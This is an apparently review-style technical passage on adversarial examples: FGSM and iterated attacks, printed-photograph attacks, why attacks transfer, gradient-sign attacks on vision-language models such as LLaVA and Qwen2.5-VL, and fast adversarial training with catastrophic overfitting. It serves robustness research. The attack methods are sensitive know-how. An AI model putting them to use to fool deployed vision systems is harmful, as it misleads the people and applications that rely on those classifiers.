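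Defended networks resist most transferred examples, but an attacker does much better with a substitute network trained in the same way. FGSM examples from an undefended network lowered the accuracy of the defended CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group only from 87.3% to 85.6%. FGSM examples from a second network with the same defence lowered it to 67.0%, and examples made on that second network with PGD, the iterated attack, lowered it slightly further, to 64.2%.

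Dong and colleagues proposed a momentum version of the iterated attack in 2018 to get both a high success rate and good transfer. It keeps a running total m of the gradients, each divided by its L1 norm, and steps along the sign of the total:

m_{t+1} = μ · m_t + g(x_t)/‖g(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(m_{t+1}))

The constant μ controls how much weight the attack gives to gradients from earlier steps. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel in three successive steps are 3, 2 and −1. The running totals are 3, 5 and 4, so the attack brightens the pixel all three times, whereas the basic method would darken it at the third step. A direction that holds over several steps is less likely to depend on a small irregularity of the source network.

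### Printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the attack still works after the adversarial images are printed and photographed. They printed the images on office paper, photographed the sheets by hand with a phone in normal indoor light, and cropped the pictures automatically using codes in the corners of each sheet. Inception v3 then classified the photographs. The table gives its accuracy at an ε of 16, with 102 randomly chosen images for each attack. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly after printing and photographing.

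| Attack | Digital adversarial images | Photographed adversarial images | Photographed unaltered images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points, but the reversal is too large to be due to chance. FGSM's advantage is plausible because its effect is the sum of many contributions. The attack changes almost every pixel by the full ε, so a camera can disrupt a large share of these contributions before the total becomes harmless. Iterated attacks make finer changes that depend more on exact combinations of pixel values.

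A second test supports this. Kurakin's group selected images for which the network was at least 80% confident in the wrong answer after the digital attack. Once the images were printed, the network's accuracy was only 5.1% for FGSM. For the basic iterative method it was 60.0%, which is worse for the attacker than choosing images at random. With the iterative method, the network's high confidence in the wrong answer seems to come from details that printing destroys.

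FGSM's advantage depends on a large ε. At an ε of 2, printing and photographing destroyed 61% of its successful examples. Tests with simulated distortions suggest that blur, noise and JPEG compression cause more of this damage than changes in brightness and contrast. Brightness and contrast changes undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterated ones.

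The group also tested printed images on a phone's image-recognition app, whose network they hadn't used to make the images. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine and mislabelled the adversarial versions. They didn't measure a success rate for this demonstration, and in their main experiment the camera pointed almost straight at the page. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that such prints seem to work only in limited conditions. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes altered road signs that fooled classifiers in drive-by tests, even though some researchers had argued that changing distances and angles make these attacks harmless to self-driving cars. The signs' designers had optimised them for changing conditions, which plain FGSM doesn't do.

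*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with FGSM and PGD at 2 to 16 pixel steps and added a correction for the printer and camera. The correction was to photograph the current printout, compute the gradient at the photograph, and apply it to the digital image as if printing had changed nothing. The same technique defeats the rounding defence. The correction reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, although the rates are very rough because there were only six test images. The corrected examples worked poorly in digital form.

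### Why different networks make the same mistakes

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that transfer occurs because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, all coming to resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier's weights are stable because learning generalises, so two networks end up with gradients whose signs largely agree. The agreement between the maxout network and the softmax classifier fits this explanation well. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, and acknowledged that it doesn't explain every shared mistake.

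Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2019. They argued that images contain patterns that predict the label, even on new images, but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Training only for accuracy encourages a network to use these patterns. In their account, two networks make the same mistakes because they have learned the same fragile patterns from the data.

To test this, the group altered each training image so that an existing network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, such as a picture of a dog labelled as a cat. But a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The perturbations must have contained information about the real classes, since nothing else in the images matched their new labels.

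The two explanations are largely compatible, because one describes how a network responds to an input and the other why its weights have the values they do. A linear classifier can use fragile patterns too, so the 84.6% agreement fits both. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which also fits both explanations and counts against the idea that the networks merely memorised the same quirks of individual images.

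They differ over whether the sensitivity is useful. If fragile patterns help a network classify ordinary images, removing its sensitivity to them should lower accuracy. The defended networks on RobustBench are, on average, less accurate on ordinary images, but that loss could also come from the difficulty of training a robust network. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues removed most of the sensitivity without lowering accuracy, which means that much of the sensitivity FGSM adds up there was useless to the classifier. The relabelling experiment is stronger evidence for useful fragile patterns than either comparison, although it doesn't show what share of a network's sensitivity comes from them.

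### Studies of vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models take an image and text and produce text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. They have no fixed list of classes, but an attacker can still define a loss, for example on the words of the correct answer, compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, and apply the same sign step.

Recent studies mostly use iterated versions of FGSM. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) used repeated FGSM steps to attack four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Phi-3.5-Vision. Each model was asked to describe the altered image in one sentence, and in targeted attacks a judge decided whether the sentence fitted the image the attacker wanted the model to see. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tested LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD rather than FGSM because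 PGD is much better at finding adversarial examples. *PDA* (2026), which studies a defence for LLaVA-1.5 that rephrases the text at random, also uses PGD as its standard white-box attack and adds an adaptive attack that averages over the rephrasings. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) mentions FGSM as background and treats PGD as a standard measure of robustness.

*Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes success rates at a budget of 2 pixel steps, a barely visible change. TeCoA and FARE, the two defences in the table, continue a model's training on adversarial images. APGD is the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses.

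| Defence | Performance without an attack | PGD success rate | APGD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| TeCoA | 68.0% | 62.6% | 53.9% |
| FARE | 65.6% | 63.4% | 68.6% |

Both defences lowered ordinary performance by about twenty points, and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The two defences look equally robust under PGD, but FARE is almost 15 points worse under APGD. The choice of attack can change which defence appears better, even among iterated attacks.

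## Training networks on the attack's own examples

FGSM adds only one forward and one backward pass to a training step, so it can supply fresh adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on the average of two losses:

½ · L(x) + ½ · L(x + ε · sign(g))

They recomputed the gradient g from the current weights at every step, so the examples always exploited the network's latest weaknesses. The equal weighting was a first guess that they didn't tune. To first order, this objective penalises the L1 norm of g, so a network can lower the loss by becoming less sensitive to its inputs. It can also lower the loss on FGSM examples without becoming robust, which caused most of the later problems.

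On MNIST, with an ε of 0.25, this training cut a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still overconfident when wrong, averaging 81.4% confidence. Its error on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of only ten digits out of 10,000. The improvement was clearer in a larger network, whose error on unaltered digits was 1.14% with ordinary training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with adversarial training.

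Kurakin and colleagues found no such benefit on ImageNet, where adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by up to a percentage point. They suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset but hurts one that already fits its training images poorly.

### Training on noise of the same size

Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε differs from an FGSM perturbation only in the signs of the changes. Goodfellow's group used this noise as a control, along with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

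| Training images | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise of ±ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Unaltered and FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on random noise barely helped because the first-order effects of random signs average to zero. The expected training loss therefore contains no term in ‖g‖₁, and nothing pushes the sensitivities down.

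This is good evidence for the adding-up account, since a network evidently doesn't learn to resist the attack just by seeing large pixel changes. The 17.9% figure makes the trained network look more resistant than it is, because the test used the same attack as the training, but that can't explain why noise did so little.

On ImageNet, training on random noise slightly lowered accuracy under FGSM. With ε set to 16 pixel steps, Kurakin and colleagues measured 36.7% accuracy for an ordinary network and 32.7% for one trained on random ±ε noise. A network trained on one-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class reached 72.2%.

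### Why L1 weight decay is not equivalent

L1 weight decay adds a multiple of the weights' L1 norm to the training loss. In logistic regression, FGSM training also involves ‖w‖₁, but in a different place. With s as the margin and λ as the strength of the weight decay, the two losses on an image are:

- Weight decay: ln(1 + exp(−s)) + λ · ‖w‖₁
- Training on FGSM examples alone: ln(1 + exp(ε · ‖w‖₁ − s))

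Weight decay pushes ‖w‖₁ down with constant strength λ, however well the classifier is doing. In FGSM training, the strength is ε times the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class on the attacked image. If the attack lowers the margin by 2, an image with a margin of 2 ends up on the boundary and contributes a push of 0.5ε, while an image with a margin of 8 contributes only 0.0025ε. Because the push fades once margins are much larger than the attack can remove, Goodfellow and colleagues describe weight decay as the more pessimistic of the two.

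Weight decay overestimates the danger even more when there are several classes, because it penalises each class's weights as if a single perturbation could line up with all of them, which is usually impossible. The overestimate is larger still in a deep network. Goodfellow's group trained maxout networks successfully on FGSM examples with an ε of 0.25, but an L1 penalty of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the error on the training set above 5%. Smaller penalties allowed the network to learn but didn't improve it.

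### Label leaking

A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to identify the true label from the perturbation, because the perturbation's signs depend on that label. For the four-pixel cat photograph, the signs are (−1, +1, +1, −1) if the label is "cat" and (+1, −1, +1, −1) if the label is "ship".

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking when an Inception v3 network trained on FGSM examples did better on attacked photographs than on unaltered ones. It correctly classified 88.7% of photographs attacked with FGSM at 8 pixel steps, but only 76.6% of unaltered photographs. When they trained and tested with attacks that used the least likely class instead of the true label, accuracy was 77.3% without an attack and 73.4% with one. Leaking also disappeared under iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

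A label counts as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without that label. By this measure, at most 79 of 10,000 labels leaked for the 2014 MNIST network at an ε of 0.3. Leaking therefore explains little of the drop in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Using the network's own prediction as the label prevents leaking in a test, but it worked poorly in training. A network trained that way had 40.0% accuracy under FGSM at 16 pixel steps, barely above the 36.7% of an ordinary network. Kurakin's group instead recommends training on examples aimed at a random class or the least likely one.

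### Gradient masking after one-step training

Training with an attack that didn't use the image's label still left the network vulnerable to iterated attacks, which reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced this to the training objective, which rewards two solutions equally. The network can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget is harmful, or it can bend its loss near each training image so that the one-step attack misses the harmful perturbations that exist.

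A comparison of the one-step attack with an iterated one on 1,000 images tested which solution the ImageNet network had learned. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterated attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the two perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so on the adversarially trained network the one-step signs were almost unrelated to those the iterated attack found.

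The gradient's average norm was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10). Based on gradient size alone, the trained network should have been more vulnerable to a one-step attack. It was still sensitive to small changes in individual pixels, but shifting every pixel according to the gradient's signs at the original image no longer made their effects add up.

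Tramèr and colleagues exposed this by starting the attack with a small random step. They used half of the allowed perturbation for a step with random signs and the other half for a step along the gradient signs at the new point. The error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the attack still computed only one gradient. Taking two gradient steps gave 58.3%, so the network's gradients at the original images were worse than random directions for starting an attack.

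The network also misclassified 35% to 36% of the examples made on three undefended networks, a higher error rate than on its own one-step examples. The MNIST network from 2014 had already shown a small gap in the same direction, with an error rate of 19.6% on examples from the undefended network and 17.9% on its own.

Tramèr's group proposed generating some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients don't depend on the network being trained. For one version of Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate from transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, and the one-step attack again reached 18% of the iterated attack's loss. But iterated attacks using the network's own gradients could still defeat it.

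### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2020 most researchers regarded FGSM training as ineffective and used PGD, which takes several times as long. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived FGSM training with one change. They started each attack at a random point within ε of the original image, took a single sign step of size α, and clipped the result to stay within ε. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

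| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training. The claim holds against the 45.8% that Mądry's group reported in 2017, but PGD training with the same modern speed-ups scored almost five points higher and took nearly six times as long as their method.

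The zeros are cases of what they named catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training works at first, but then, within about one epoch (one pass through the training images), the network loses its robustness to PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around epoch 23. Accuracy on the test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been close to the best available attack.

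*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that accuracy under FGSM rises on the test images too, so the network has overfitted the attack rather than the training images. The same collapse occurs in training with a one-step version of DeepFool.

### How the loss bends within the budget

A classifier with one input shows how a network can defeat FGSM while remaining vulnerable. Suppose it classifies an image correctly with a margin of 1, and ε is 0.1. Within 0.01 of the image, the margin falls by 5 per unit as the input rises. Everywhere else, it rises by 35 per unit. Two ReLUs are enough to produce these changes in slope.

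FGSM follows the gradient at the image and raises the input by 0.1. The margin first falls to 0.95 and then rises to 4.1, so the classifier becomes more confident in the correct answer. Lowering the input by 0.1 would have reduced the margin to −2.1 and caused an error. FGSM misses this error because the image sits on a kink, covering a tenth of the permitted range, where the gradient has the opposite sign to the steep slope on either side. Training on FGSM examples doesn't penalise that steep slope because the attack always moves the input away from the error.

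The same thing can happen with thousands of inputs if the gradient's signs at the original image no longer match those of the average gradient along the attack's path. The Jacobian's entries change so much within the perturbation budget that the inputs' contributions cancel, as they do for random noise. An attacker who recomputes the gradient along the way can make the contributions add up again.

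Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

average of cos(g(x), g(x + η)), with each η_i drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

The value is 1 if the loss is linear over the whole region and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. In the one-input classifier it is −0.8, because the two gradients agree in sign only a tenth of the time. In their experiments, alignment dropped sharply when the collapse occurred. They also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter was enough to make the loss highly nonlinear near the images.

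### What the random start does

Wong's group thought that a random start helped by making the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM always moves every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with each pixel's change pushed to exactly +ε or −ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0.0% for FGSM training. Perturbations of the FGSM form can therefore work as well in training as ordinary PGD perturbations, provided that an iterated attack chooses their signs.

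Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. The mean square change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With a random start, an ε of 8/255 and an α of 10/255, the root-mean-square perturbation per input value is about 7/255. Raising α to 16/255 increases it to 8/255, the same as for plain FGSM, and Wong's random-start training collapsed at that setting. With early stopping, FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

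A random start only raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. This directly discourages the loss from bending near the training inputs. In their tests, FGSM training with the penalty remained stable at larger ε and gave results close to those of ten-step PGD training.

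In 2022, De Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which needs less computation. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) says the method draws the starting noise from a range wider than ε and adjusts the step size to match. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) adds that it also drops the clipping. The explanation based on length doesn't easily account for the method's success. Noise drawn from twice the budget has a root-mean-square size of 1.15ε per pixel even before the gradient step, so these perturbations would be longer than those of plain FGSM. N-FGSM probably works because the attack can start almost anywhere, so a kink close to the image no longer protects the network. In the one-input example, nine out of ten random starts within the budget would point towards the error.

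*ZeroGrad* (2021) attributes the problem to tiny gradient entries, whose signs can flip after a slight change in the weights. FGSM still moves the corresponding inputs by the full ε, so *ZeroGrad* proposes leaving them unchanged. If the gradient entries follow a bell curve, the smallest 30% contribute only 7% of the gradient's L1 norm. Omitting them would hardly weaken the attack to first order, but would reduce the perturbation's Euclidean length by 16%.

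### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that during the collapse, the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes a trigger that the network recognises, much as in label leaking. The loss of shared features could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause, since a network that recognises the perturbation no longer needs robust features.

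Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse in much finer steps by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the one-step and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00. At finer resolution, the cosine started to fall 200 to 300 batches before the robustness did, which supports the view that the signs fail first. After that, FGSM no longer makes the images harder to classify, so the network is effectively training on clean data, which would explain why its accuracy on unaltered images improves.

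Pan also followed a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the line, while robustness fell by about three quarters. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. This conclusion is less certain than it sounds because the training used strong label smoothing, which trains the network to give moderate probabilities instead of certainty. Even a perfect prediction then has a loss of about 1.5, and a uniform guess has 2.3, so a 7.5% change is a sizeable part of the usable range. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded also suggests that the collapsed state has a lower training loss.

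Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on a set of held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. This doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually deteriorate too. Pan therefore combines the resets with a one-step method that penalises differences between the logits of the original and attacked images.

### Accuracy and cost compared with PGD training

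Pan and Yao trained ResNet-18 with more than twenty methods, using the same 100-epoch schedule for each. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at an ε of 8/255, along with Pan's later method, LIET (2025), which removes label information during training.

| Training method | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 |
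| ZeroGrad | 75.9% | 51.1% | 45.9% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 |
| Pan's method with resets | 79.7% | 54.6% | 50.5% | 63 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here only because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which comes from before the collapse. Training with N-FGSM takes a third as long as with GradAlign and produces a network that is nearly as robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, GradAlign takes longer than PGD training and produces a less robust network.

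Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The strongest version of that claim relies on their plain PGD result of 44.3% under AutoAttack, which apparently comes from training without weight averaging, whereas the one-step methods used averaging. The best one-step methods on CIFAR-10 roughly match PGD training with averaging. LIET beats PGD training by almost two points when tested with PGD but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack, so the PGD test probably overstates LIET's robustness.

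Pan's method matches PGD training on CIFAR-10 in about half the time and slightly beats it on CIFAR-100, with 27.2% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 26.9%. The resets contributed little to most of these results, since they occurred in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and none of the CIFAR-100 runs. They are useful as a safeguard, because two of four CIFAR-10 runs without them collapsed to about 7.5%. Pan acknowledges that four runs of the method without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

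One-step methods can also fail when the dataset changes. NuAT, which penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images across a whole batch, reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with averaging reached 26.9%. Other researchers are trying to account for the curvature of the loss directly. *SORA* (2026) proposes a second-order attack for fast training, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* trains with a quadratic upper bound on the loss.
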